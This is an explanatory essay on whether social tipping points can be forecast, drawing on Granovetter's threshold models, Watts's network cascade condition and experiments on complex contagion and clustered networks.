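# Whether the timing of social tipping points can be forecast

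## What a social tipping point is and what a forecast of one must say

Most social change is slow, but a protest, a new habit or a political coalition can stay small for years and then draw in most of a population within weeks. Researchers call the level of participation or pressure at which this happens a social tipping point. Beyond it, change reinforces itself and carries most of the group to a new state. The usual political example is the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, which surprised rulers, participants and outside observers. Whether anyone could have predicted their timing is a harder question than whether tipping points exist.

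### Thresholds and a crowd of 100

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. Its main example is joining a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the riot grows. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will break a window alone, and someone with a threshold of 80 will wait until 80 others have joined. The model also applies to strikes, migration, birth control and walking out of a dull lecture.

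In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A cascade is a run of adoptions in which each one makes further ones more likely, and the people who start it are the seed.

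If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the riot ends with one participant. The instigator breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, too little for a survey to detect. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Because two crowds with almost the same average attitudes can behave in opposite ways, it is risky to infer what a crowd's members wanted from what the crowd did.

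The example is contrived, because a chain with exactly one person at each step is about as fragile as a chain can be. Granovetter therefore also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below x, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing at the first point where F(r) = r. He gave 100 people an average threshold of 25 and varied only the spread around it. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. With a slightly larger standard deviation, it jumps to nearly 100.

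The extreme sensitivity is confined to crowds near the critical value. By the same formula, a standard deviation of 5 produces no riot and one of 20 produces a nearly universal one, and fairly rough data would be enough to distinguish those two crowds. However, people most want forecasts about crowds near the critical value.

A related idea is critical mass, the smallest committed group that can bring the rest of a population over to its behaviour. It is one person in the first crowd and two in the altered crowd, because a second unconditional rioter there would set off everyone else. No single percentage holds across real populations. *Positive tipping points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 10 to 43 percent from models and empirical studies, depending on things like trust and network structure.

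Granovetter's basic model also assumes that everyone watches everyone else. When he gave friends more influence than strangers, simulated riots in the first crowd usually ended with a single rioter, while those in the altered crowd rarely grew past five or ten people. Who knows whom can therefore matter as much as what people want. Duncan Watts's later network model develops this point.

### Why thresholds are hard to see

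A forecaster who knew everyone's threshold could make the forecast with arithmetic, provided the thresholds did not change. But a threshold is a disposition to act in a situation that has mostly not happened yet. Granovetter compared it to a demand curve, which describes what people would buy at prices nobody has charged.

People also hide what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Citizens who fear punishment, or just disapproval, support in public what they dislike in private. On his account, East Europeans before 1989 misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. By staying silent, each opponent made the government look stronger to the others, so opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. This concealment also removes the evidence that a sudden change is coming. *When Do Institutions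 Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes simulations that test whether Kuran's model explains why such political cascades are possible but rare.

Concealment can also happen without a dictatorship, as in Granovetter's example of a village where women adopt family planning quietly because they expect to be judged. Enough of them may have adopted it to meet many of their neighbours' thresholds, but the neighbours don't know that and so don't adopt it themselves.

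Even honest respondents may not know their own thresholds. Most people asked how many colleagues would have to walk out before they did would be guessing, because they have never been in that situation. Granovetter noted that someone with a threshold of 17 percent may be unable to tell 15 percent participation from 20 percent, yet in the crowd of 100, an error of one person was enough to change the predicted outcome.

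Thresholds also change. When police arrive, rioting becomes riskier for most of a crowd but more attractive to some committed opponents. Granovetter insisted that a person's threshold depends on the situation and can differ from one riot to the next, but he thought thresholds often stay stable long enough to produce a predictable outcome. That seems reasonable for a riot lasting one evening, but much less so for a campaign lasting several years, during which laws, leaders and the news all change.

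After people have joined, the order in which they did so gives a rough measure of their thresholds, which can be used to forecast adoption elsewhere. Granovetter reports one such attempt, a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. Where his equations explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than ordinary regression. Where they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were close to 100 percent accurate. This is encouraging evidence that levels of adoption can be predicted in similar villages when there is an earlier case to learn from. But some of his variables could not have been measured before the period he was predicting, so the study does not show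 that anyone could have made the forecast at the time.

### Four forecasts that share one name

"This is going to tip" can mean at least four things. Suppose people use a messaging app mainly because their friends do, and some have started to leave.

The claim that most of the users could leave if a few more did is about susceptibility, and it can be true for years without anything happening. Granovetter imagined a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds, as in the first crowd, and where random groups of 100 gather in the square. In 37 percent of gatherings there is no instigator, and in another 14 percent there is one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So just over half of the gatherings end with one rioter or none, even though the city stays the same. Someone can therefore be right that the city is riot-prone without knowing whether a particular gathering will turn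 into a riot.

*Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (2014) recommends roughly this kind of susceptibility forecast, which maps the conditions under which cascades could occur instead of trying to predict them. Early-warning signals, such as rising variance in a time series, are mostly of this kind too, since they are supposed to show that a system is becoming less stable but don't give a date. A susceptibility forecast succeeds if the systems rated as fragile tip more often than those rated as solid. It has to name a period, because otherwise a year without tipping could never count as evidence against it.

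Will half the users have left by 1 June? This is the forecast that most people want, and four measures apply to it:

- Calibration: of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, about 20 percent should happen.
- Brier score: the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event and 0 for no event, so that lower is better and a constant answer of 50 percent earns 0.25.
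- Lead time: the interval between the forecast and the event, which has to be long enough for someone to use the warning.
- False alarms: warnings after which nothing happens within the stated period.

Some of these scores can be misleadingly good when events are rare. Suppose 2 percent of governments fall to an uprising in a given year. That is the base rate, or how often the event happens before considering evidence about a particular case. A forecaster who answers "2 percent" for every country every year would be well calibrated and earn a Brier score of about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, without knowing anything about any particular country. Forecasts should therefore be compared with the base rate, and a good score should come with some ability to pick out the cases that do tip.

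The length of the window also matters, because a longer window gives the event more chances to occur. If each gathering in a city has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, the chance of at least one large riot in ten independent gatherings is 65 percent. It is much easier to forecast that a riot will happen sometime this decade than that one will happen this month, and a track record on one kind of forecast should not be used to support the other.

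A forecast must also estimate what share of users will eventually leave. Dodds (2008), in *Contagion*, a set of lecture slides on networks, lists the chance that spreading takes off and how far it then goes as separate questions. In Granovetter's model of a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve, when the spread of those thresholds is near its critical value, either about six people join or nearly everyone does. A forecast of 50 would be badly wrong in both cases. A better forecast gives a probability for each outcome, or a range. Such forecasts succeed if their 80 percent ranges contain the true figure about 80 percent of the time and are narrow enough to be useful.

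Knowing that people are about to leave an app does not settle which of three rivals they will move to. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling found that models of this type can have several resting points. The same preferences can therefore support more than one final arrangement. The forecaster should put a probability on each candidate, and the forecast can be graded with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps between probability and outcome across all the candidates. It should be compared with a simple rule, such as picking whichever app is ahead now, and needs to do better.

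### The dispute over the term

There is little agreement on what counts as tipping, which makes these forecasts hard to score. The term "tipping point" comes from research in the 1950s on racial segregation in American cities, where Morton Grodzins described white residents leaving a neighbourhood once the non-white share of its population passed some level. Use of the term grew exponentially after Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* appeared in 2000, with newspapers slightly ahead of academic journals, according to *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics*.

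Critics of the term mainly object that it now covers almost any large or fast change. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) doubt that one concept can teach anyone much when it covers ocean currents, the Amazon, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. They add that later evidence casts doubt on even the original account of neighbourhood tipping, and that changes that look abrupt often have causes going back decades. The word "point" also suggests a precision that may not exist. In some climate models, a major Atlantic current collapses in one run but not in another under identical greenhouse gas emissions. When the same process restarts from identical conditions, any variation that remains is inherent unpredictability, which better measurement cannot remove.

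Supporters of the concept have sometimes invited this criticism. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which change becomes self-perpetuating, with effects that are "frequently abrupt and often irreversible". It explicitly allows for tipping points that are neither, so a forecast based on this definition would be hard to prove wrong.

Abrams, Pereira and colleagues defend the term "tipping point" in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), but concede that people apply it too broadly. They propose reserving it for changes that pass three tests.

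At a social tipping point, change must reinforce itself. The gain g measures this. A small extra change of size Δx produces a further change of g × Δx at the next step, and the process propels itself when g is above 1. In Granovetter's crowd, g is the slope of F, or roughly how many new rioters each additional rioter brings in. This test rules out some very sudden events. When it starts to rain, a whole street puts up umbrellas within a minute, but nearly everyone is responding to the rain rather than to other umbrellas.

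A social tipping point must also show threshold behaviour, meaning that a small additional push produces a large response. The response need only be abrupt relative to whatever is doing the pushing, so the collapse of an ice sheet over millennia can qualify. Abrams and colleagues rate threshold behaviour as the weakest of the three properties in social systems, because people can see a threshold coming and act to shift it. The threshold also depends on several conditions at once. For example, the price at which drivers switch to electric cars varies with charging stations, fuel costs and what the neighbours drive.

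Finally, the new state must persist even if the original push goes away. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) describes the strong form of this, hysteresis, in which the tipping point for returning to the old state differs from the tipping point for leaving it.

The tests usefully exclude some cases. Abrams and colleagues reject smartphones, which had network effects and lock-in but spread without a sharp threshold. They are less convincing when they accept electric cars as a case of tipping, because their evidence of a threshold is an S-shaped adoption curve, and plenty of ordinary products follow one too. Kopp and colleagues prefer to report abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification separately. That looks safer for forecasting, because a forecast can then be right about one trait and wrong about another. The traits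 also take different amounts of time to check. A forecaster can check on 1 June whether half the users have left, but may need years to find out whether they have left for good.

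## Theory: when a small event can set off a cascade across a network

Granovetter's model assumes that everyone in a crowd can see everyone else. That suits a riot in a square, but in most other settings people learn what others are doing from a few friends and colleagues. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives thresholds to people who can see only their own contacts. Watts derived a formula for when one adopter can set off a global cascade, meaning one that reaches a sizeable share of the whole network. A forecaster could in principle check this condition before anyone adopts.

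### How the model works

A network consists of nodes, which here stand for people or organisations, and the ties between them. A person's neighbours are the people whose choices he or she can see. The number of neighbours, k, varies from person to person and averages z across the network. Everyone chooses between two options, such as joining or staying out. Watts points out that even treaties and political coalitions, which are complicated to negotiate, fit this description, because once one exists, each possible member either joins or doesn't.

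In this model, a person's threshold is the share of their own neighbours who must join before they will. Someone with a threshold of 0.25 and four neighbours will join after one of them does, while someone with the same threshold and 12 neighbours will wait for three.

At the start nobody has adopted. Then the seed, either one randomly chosen person or a tiny share of the population, adopts. Everyone else adopts if the share of adopters among their neighbours has reached their threshold. Adopters never switch back, and the process continues until nobody else has a reason to adopt.

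The ties are random and sparse, so a small seed's neighbours almost never know one another. Early on, almost nobody has more than one adopting neighbour, so the seed can grow only through people for whom one is enough. These are the vulnerable nodes, whose threshold is at most 1/k if they have k neighbours. Everybody else is stable. If every threshold is 0.18, people with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, because one in five is 20 percent, and people with six or more are stable, because one in six is about 17 percent. A person can therefore be vulnerable because they are easily persuaded or just because they have few friends.

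### The cascade condition

A large number of vulnerable people is not enough. If they live in small groups with stable people all round them, the cascade converts the group next to the seed and stops there. For one seed to reach a sizeable share of a very large network, the vulnerable people must link up into a single connected cluster that itself takes up a sizeable share. Watts showed that such a cluster exists when

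Σ k(k − 1) · ρₖ · pₖ > z

The sum runs over every possible number of neighbours k. Here pₖ is the share of people with k neighbours, ρₖ is the share of those people who are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours.

The formula is easier to understand after dividing both sides by z and following a single tie outward from a new adopter, as Dodds (2017) does in *A simple person's approach to understanding the contagion condition for spreading processes*. The chance that the tie leads to a person with k neighbours is k · pₖ / z, because someone with ten ties is ten times as likely to be reached as someone with one. That person converts with probability ρₖ and, if converted, exposes the other k − 1 neighbours. The product of these three quantities, summed over all k, is the average number of new exposures that each exposure produces. This is the network version of the gain, and it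 works like the reproduction number of a disease. A cascade from a tiny seed can keep growing only if the gain is above 1.

People with more neighbours can pass the behaviour to more others, but they are also harder to convert, because a single adopter makes up a smaller share of their neighbours. The condition therefore usually holds between a lower and an upper value of z, a range that Watts calls the cascade window. For some sets of thresholds, no value of z meets the condition.

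Once the vulnerable cluster has adopted, many stable people adopt too, because they now have several adopting neighbours. In Watts's simulations, global cascades reached nearly everyone with any chain of ties to the seed, even when the vulnerable cluster was small. This need not happen with other thresholds, and Dodds gives an example in which global cascades stop at half the population.

### A worked example

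Suppose every threshold is 0.18 and ties form independently at random. The number of neighbours then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events, with pₖ = e^(−z) · z^k / k!. Since ρₖ is 1 up to k = 5 and 0 beyond it, the condition simplifies to

z · P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) > 1

where P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) is the chance that a Poisson count with mean z comes out at 3 or lower. This holds when z is between about 1.02 and 5.76.

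If every threshold is 0.21 instead, a person with five neighbours needs two adopters. The 3 in the formula becomes a 2, and the upper limit falls to about 3.86. In a society where people have five neighbours on average, the gain is 1.33 with thresholds of 0.18 and 0.62 with thresholds of 0.21. After ten steps, one exposure has become about 17 with the lower thresholds and less than a hundredth of an exposure with the higher ones. An error of three percentage points in the measured threshold therefore reverses the forecast. The vulnerable share of the population changes much less, from 62 to 44 percent. In theory, then, nearly half the population can be ready to follow a single neighbour without any risk that one person will set off a global cascade.

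Most small errors in measuring the threshold would do no harm here. Mistaking 0.17 for 0.20, for example, makes no difference, because someone with five neighbours still needs one adopter and someone with six still needs two. But an error that crosses 0.20 matters a great deal, because above that value someone with five neighbours needs two adopters. Granovetter doubted how well people know their own thresholds, so a survey is unlikely to be accurate enough.

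But the example exaggerates the problem by giving everyone the same threshold. If thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gain at z = 5 is about 1.77 when the average threshold is 0.18 and 1.13 when it is 0.21. Both gains are above 1, so both societies are susceptible and the same error does not change the forecast. The error would still matter closer to the edge of the window.

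Watts's equations also give the chance that a randomly placed seed sets off a cascade. With every threshold at 0.18, this chance is about 70 percent when people have an average of z = 5 contacts, 38 percent at z = 5.5, and zero at z = 5.76. Even a forecaster who knew every threshold exactly would do badly if their estimate of z were off by 0.5.

### Why cascades give warning in sparse networks but not in dense ones

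At the lower edge of the window, where people have about one tie each, nearly everyone is vulnerable, and cascades stop because they run out of ties to travel along. Watts found in simulations that cascade sizes there followed a power law, with cascades at least 100 times as large occurring about a tenth as often. Somebody keeping records would therefore probably see a number of medium cascades before a huge one.

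Even this warning isn't guaranteed. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007) found in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* that under some conditions the average cascade size also jumps at the sparse edge instead of growing smoothly.

At the upper edge, ties are plentiful, but most people have too many neighbours for one adopter to sway them. Nearly every shock dies out at once. Very occasionally, one reaches the vulnerable cluster, and the dense ties then carry it to almost everyone. The distribution of cascade sizes therefore has two separate peaks, one at tiny cascades and one at the whole network. In 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 neighbours, Watts saw a single global cascade and no medium-sized ones that could have served as a warning.

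If a society had a 1 in 1,000 chance of tipping at each shock and received one shock a week, it would take about 19 years on average to tip. It would have a 61 percent chance of surviving the first 500 shocks, so a forecaster who had seen 500 shocks fail could barely distinguish it from a society that cannot tip.

Most seeds succeed well inside the window, so a society there would tip after its first few shocks. A society that has withstood hundreds of shocks is probably outside the window or close to one of its edges, and if its ties are dense, those two cases look alike. This assumes that thresholds and ties stay the same. If they drift, a society can enter the window after years outside it, and the date of tipping then depends on when it enters and how soon the next shock comes.

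It is unclear how many real societies resemble the dense case. Watts conceded that there was too little data on real cascades to tell in which systems their sizes follow a power law and in which the distribution of sizes has two peaks.

### Well-connected people, and the effects of variety

A shock that starts with a well-connected person is more likely to reach the vulnerable cluster. If that cluster contains a share S of the network, the chance that a person with k neighbours is connected to it is 1 − (1 − S)^k. When S is 1 percent, that chance is about 5 percent for a person with five neighbours and about 39 percent for one with 50.

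How much this helps depends on how many more ties the best-connected person has than an average person. Near the edges of the window, the best-connected person's advantage is roughly the ratio of the two numbers. It is large in networks where a few people have very many ties, and fairly large near the sparse edge of a Poisson network, where the average is about one. Near the dense edge, nobody has many more ties than average, and people with average connections start most of the rare global cascades because there are so many such people. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks*, a 2020 paper on choosing seeds by their number of ties, also found that fewer seeds were needed to start a cascade when they were well connected. However, using well-connected seeds did not reduce the number of links between communities that a cascade needed to spread from one to the next.

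Watts's window widens when thresholds vary more around the same average, because some people then have both low thresholds and many ties, which makes them ideal early adopters. But the window shrinks when the number of ties varies more, with a few people holding very many, because the vulnerable people are then mostly those with few neighbours to pass the behaviour to.

### Larger seeds and cascades outside the window

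The cascade condition strictly applies to a vanishingly small seed in an infinitely large network. Gleeson and Cahalane calculated the average cascade size for larger seeds and found that a small change in seed size can determine whether global cascades are possible. By their equations, a seed of one person in 1,000 raises the upper limit in the worked example from 5.76 to about 6.4, because some stable people then have two adopting neighbours from the start.

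Far outside the window, a cascade needs a much larger seed, but the line between too small and large enough is sharp. *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule* (Whitney, 2009) simulated networks of 4,500 people with an average of 11.5 neighbours, in which only people with four neighbours or fewer were vulnerable. Seeds of 210 people (4.7 percent of the population) never tipped the network. Seeds of 220 did so in 30 percent of runs, seeds of 230 in 90 percent, and seeds of 240 (5.3 percent) every time. The outcome is therefore easy to forecast for most seed sizes but uncertain within that narrow range.

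In some of the successful runs in that band, the number of new adopters fell at each step and hovered near zero before rising sharply, a pattern Whitney calls "near death". Anyone tracking only new adopters would have expected these cascades to fail. A better guide is the number of people who are one adopter short of their threshold, who aren't included in a count of adopters because they haven't acted yet. Whitney calculated that about 620 of the 4,500 must be in that position for a faltering cascade to sustain itself, and runs that died out had mostly stayed below the required level.

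Single seeds can also succeed slightly above the theoretical limit, because real networks are finite. Watts saw this in his own simulations, and *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, an earlier paper by Whitney, explains how. When two converted people in a small vulnerable cluster share a stable neighbour who needs two adopters, that neighbour converts and carries the behaviour into another cluster. Cascades that spread this way took over whole networks of 10,000 people even when the largest vulnerable cluster had only 21 members. Where people with up to five neighbours were vulnerable, as in the worked example, such cascades still occurred in networks averaging up to about 6.5 neighbours per person.

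Whitney generated several networks of 9,000 people with almost identical average numbers of ties and tried 2,000 single seeds in each. Most of the networks produced between 0 and 15 complete cascades, but one that happened to contain an unusually large vulnerable cluster produced 188. The chance that a shock would succeed therefore ranged from almost zero to 9 percent, and a forecaster could not have detected this difference from the average number of ties.

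### What a forecaster could know beforehand

The only random part of this model is how it assigns ties, thresholds and seeds. Once these are assigned, the final set of adopters is fixed, whatever order people decide in, so any uncertainty about the outcome comes from missing information. In that respect, outcomes are easier to forecast in the model than they are likely to be in the real world.

Someone who knows people's thresholds and ties can compute whether their network is susceptible to cascades. In *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions*, Gleeson and Porter (2017) derived a version of the cascade condition that uses the complete map of a particular network and is practical even for large networks. They applied it to several real networks, giving people hypothetical thresholds spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. Above a critical value of that maximum, cascades become impossible.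 For Facebook ties at the California Institute of Technology, the critical value was 0.98 whether they used the full map or only the number of ties each person had. For users of the encryption program PGP, it was 0.94 with the full map and 0.78 with the counts. If the full-map result is right, someone using only the counts would wrongly rule out cascades in the PGP network for any maximum between 0.78 and 0.94.

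These tests used real ties but hypothetical thresholds. Gleeson and Porter say that estimating thresholds from data involves "some difficulty and arguably circular reasoning". If researchers infer thresholds from when each person adopted, using those thresholds to explain the same adoptions proves little.

Identifying the trigger takes more detailed knowledge. In Whitney's networks of 4,500 people, successful seeds touched about three vulnerable clusters averaging five members, while unsuccessful ones touched one or two clusters averaging two. The difference lay in the thresholds and ties of the people around the seed, so an observer who saw only one person changing their mind would miss it.

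Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes*, tested how well partial information about the seeds and the people near them predicts the size of a cascade. They simulated networks of 1,000 people with 5, 10 or 20 seeds, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. On random networks, their regressions explained 32 percent of the variation in cascade size on average. This fell to 22 percent when they left out the thresholds of people two steps from the seeds. The number of easily persuaded people next to the seeds mattered in every regression, while the number of ties hardly ever did.

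These forecasts missed most of the variation even though they used the exact thresholds of the people around each seed, which nobody has in practice. A better statistical method might extract more from the same facts. The people around an event do appear to matter more than the fame of whoever starts it, which suggests where forecasters should look.

A cascade's size can also depend on where it starts. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure*, a 2025 paper on networks with distinct parts, reports cascades from 500 different single seeds on a network of a million nodes. The cascades came in two sizes, one large and one intermediate, and at one setting about 10 percent of seeds led to each. The standard analysis found only the larger size, so a forecaster who relied on it would miss the intermediate one.

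### What the model leaves out

The model's steps don't correspond to fixed lengths of time. To forecast whether a cascade will come by 1 June, a forecaster also has to know how often shocks arrive and how quickly people notice what their neighbours have done. *Computational Human Dynamics*, a 2019 work on models of human behaviour, adds that the model deals with sudden cascades from a single trigger, whereas some real behaviours spread widely in other ways, including when people adopt them spontaneously.

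Spontaneous adopters might make the timing easier to forecast. Suppose that in Whitney's network of 4,500 people, ten randomly placed people a month adopt for reasons of their own and never change their minds. After 21 months there are 210 of them, and the network should tip within about the next three months. If thresholds are stable and the flow of adopters is steady, the date depends much more on their slow accumulation than on any single chance event.

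In Watts's model, people who join can never leave, so the new state persists by assumption. Real movements lose members, and a cascade that nearly dies may not recover if its early adopters give up. *On reversible cascades in scale-free and Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2010) studies a variant in which people can switch back.

These models assume that influence travels only along network ties, so they leave out events that reach everyone at once, such as an election result or a scandal. Such news could lower many people's thresholds at the same time, or create hundreds of scattered adopters, and so tip a society that no single seed could tip. A map of who knows whom would not help predict when the news will break.

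People react to the total number of adopters as well as to their friends. *Trend-driven information cascades on random networks* (2015) found that adding people who follow the general trend made global cascades rarer but larger. Such people ignore a lone adopting friend, but they join a large movement even if they know nobody in it. Dodds found something similar when he compared sparse networks with crowds in which everyone sees everyone. With some sets of thresholds, one adopter can set off the sparse network but never the crowd, because one person is a noticeable share of five friends but not of a million strangers. Accurate public information about how few people have joined can therefore hold a movement back.

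Finally, the ties in the model are random, while in real life two friends of the same person often know each other. More of this clustering can make cascades either larger or smaller, and *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) derives a test for which will happen.

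## Theory and experiment: how the clustering of ties changes the forecast

Ties among a person's friends can help or hinder a cascade, depending on what is spreading. A simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, can pass through a single contact, while a complex contagion spreads only to people who have contact with several adopters.

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) drew this distinction by counting sources rather than exposures. Someone may have to meet a carrier ten times before catching a disease, but the contagion is still simple because one carrier can be enough. If each meeting infects with probability P, the chance of infection after E meetings is 1 − (1 − P)^E, even if every meeting is with the same carrier. A complex contagion requires more than one source, so ten reminders from one friend are not enough. They expected contagion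 to be complex wherever a behaviour is costly, risky or controversial. A strike is safer to join once others have walked out, and a strange story is easier to believe from two people than from one.

Granovetter argued in 1973 that things spread further through acquaintances than through close friends, because close friends mostly know the same people. Later work showed that a handful of long ties, which connect otherwise distant people, lets news or disease cross even a very clustered network quickly. If protest spread in the same way, a forecaster who saw many long ties should expect it to arrive early, but Centola and Macy's model often implies that it will arrive later.

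### A ring of 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle. Each has ties to the two nearest people on either side, which makes 2,000 ties in all, and each adopts a behaviour once two of their contacts have. Two people side by side adopt first. The next person on each side has ties to both of them and so adopts, which gives the person after that two adopting contacts. The behaviour moves one place in each direction per step and reaches everyone in 499 steps. If one adopting contact were enough, it would move two places in each direction per step and reach everyone in 250 steps.

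Moving one end of a single tie to a random person leaves a gap where the cascade stops, because the next person has only one adopting contact, and so does the person beyond. Everyone still adopts, because the cascade also travels round the other way, but this can take almost twice as long. A second gap elsewhere would cut off everybody between the two gaps. The new long ties rarely help, since each gives some distant person just one adopting contact.

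The average cascade stops after about 100 people when 1 percent of the ties are rewired like this, and after about ten when 10 percent are. A simple contagion would arrive sooner because the same long ties would be shortcuts.

### Wide bridges

Centola and Macy explain the difference by the width of the bridges between neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood is a person and their contacts. The bridge from one neighbourhood to another is the set of ties between the members they share and the rest of the second neighbourhood, and its width is the number of those ties. A simple contagion can cross a bridge of one tie, but a complex contagion needs a bridge wide enough to give people on the far side several adopting contacts.

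On a ring where everyone has *z* contacts, the widest bridge has *z*(*z* + 2)/8 ties. If people adopt a behaviour only after *a* of their contacts have, it needs a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties to spread. With four contacts and a threshold of two, the bridge has exactly the 3 ties it needs, so any rewiring makes a gap. With ten contacts and the same threshold, 12 of the bridge's 15 ties are spare, and moderate rewiring can create shortcuts without breaking the chain.

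Shortcuts must also be wide, meaning that each needs several ties. On the four-contact ring, a working shortcut needs three long ties that land close together. Two convert a distant person, and the third helps convert one of that person's neighbours. Even on a ring of 16 people, three randomly rewired ties would almost never form such a shortcut.

Centola and Macy also simulated 40,000 people on a grid with eight neighbours each. When people needed two adopting neighbours, a moderate amount of rewiring sped up the cascade. But once about a tenth of the ties were random, cascades went abruptly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing. In a network where most people had fewer than five contacts and a few had over 100, rewiring one tie in a thousand was enough to stop almost all cascades. A 2007 companion paper by Centola, Víctor Eguíluz and Macy supports the point that such cascades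 still need wide bridges even when some people are very well connected. A hub can reach many people at once but is still only one adopting contact for each of them.

At the time, Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. The closest was a 2006 study of the blogging site LiveJournal, where people were more likely to join a community if their friends in it also knew one another. That fits the theory, but friends who know one another also tend to have similar interests, which might explain the result just as well.

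### Centola's health forum

An experiment can remove that ambiguity by deciding who is connected to whom. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not write to their buddies, but they received an email whenever a buddy registered for a health forum. Nobody outside the experiment knew of the forum or could use it, so advertising and news could not affect the result.

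Centola randomly assigned people either to a clustered network, in which buddies had buddies in common, or to a random network with the same number of ties per person. He ran six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network. Each run began with a single seed and lasted three weeks.

On average, 53.8 percent of people in the clustered networks registered, against 38.3 percent in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, which gained about one adopter an hour, compared with one every 4.3 hours in the random ones. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after only one. A third email had a smaller effect, and further emails had no detectable effect, though few people received that many.

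This is good evidence that clustering can speed up the spread of a behaviour, and that a forecaster who assumed the wrong network layout could get the arrival time wrong by a factor of about four. It is poor evidence for strict thresholds, because every run began with one seed, so the first people to follow must have acted on one signal. If everyone had needed two signals, nobody would have registered in either kind of network. Registering for a free forum under a false name is also much easier than joining a strike, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

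### When people sometimes act early

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows how much depends on those early followers. Its model keeps the threshold of two, but a person with one adopting contact also adopts with a small probability q at each step. The ring keeps its ties between immediate neighbours, and random long ties replace all the others, for an average of four ties per person. Under a strict threshold, a cascade could not take over this network.

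When q is above zero, the behaviour spreads slowly along the ring through rare early adoptions. Each adopter has about two long ties. In a population of n people, once there are roughly √n adopters in a row, two of their long ties probably lead to the same distant person, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. That person now has two adopting contacts and is certain to adopt, and the behaviour starts to spread from there too.

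Eckles and colleagues prove that, in a large population, this almost certainly takes fewer than (4√n/q)(log log n)² steps, while the original ring needs at least about n/4. The rewired network is therefore faster if the population is large and q is well above 1/√n, which is 0.1 percent for a million people. Higher thresholds require more early adoption. For a million people, the required level is about 1 percent when the threshold is three and 3 percent when it is four, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms. In Eckles and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 people and a threshold of two, the rewired network was faster once q exceeded 0.74 percent.

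Centola and Macy had also tried thresholds with a random element, and long ties still slowed the cascade. The results differ because Centola and Macy's adopters reconsidered at every step and readily dropped out, so isolated early adopters tended to quit before anyone joined them. Eckles and colleagues agree that their own result requires most adopters to stick with their choice. Their proof allows people to drop out only with a probability per step well below 1/√n. That assumption seems reasonable for buying insurance or registering for a forum, but much more doubtful for a weekly protest, where people decide each week whether to turn up.

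They then simulated spread on hundreds of real social networks, including villages in China, India and Uganda and Facebook friendships at American colleges. In the simulations, a person with two adopting contacts always adopted, while a person with one had a 5 percent chance of adopting at each step. In every set of networks, randomly rewiring 10 percent of ties reduced the average time to reach 90 percent of people. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 percent more long ties sped up the spread more than adding 25 percent more ties between friends of friends. Because the behaviour was simulated, these results depend on the assumed adoption rule.

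### Reach and reinforcement

Clustered ties expose fewer people to a behaviour than long ties do, but they expose the same people more than once. Suppose everyone has six contacts, and one person and two of that person's contacts adopt. In a random network, the three can expose 14 others. On a ring, if they are side by side, they can expose only six, but more of those six will have several adopting contacts. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) use this trade-off to explain why earlier studies disagreed.

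In their model, each exposure converts a person with probability p₁ while that person has met fewer adopters than the threshold, and with a higher probability p₂ afterwards. On a random network, the behaviour usually takes off once p₁ exceeds

p₁* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

where k is the number of contacts and T is how many steps an adopter goes on influencing others. Above this value, each adopter brings in at least one more on average, even without reinforcement. With ten contacts, p₁* is 11 percent if adopters are influential for one step and 2.3 percent if they are influential for five. A behaviour with a p₁ of 5 percent would therefore fizzle out in one case and spread widely in the other, so a forecaster also has to know how long an adoption stays visible.

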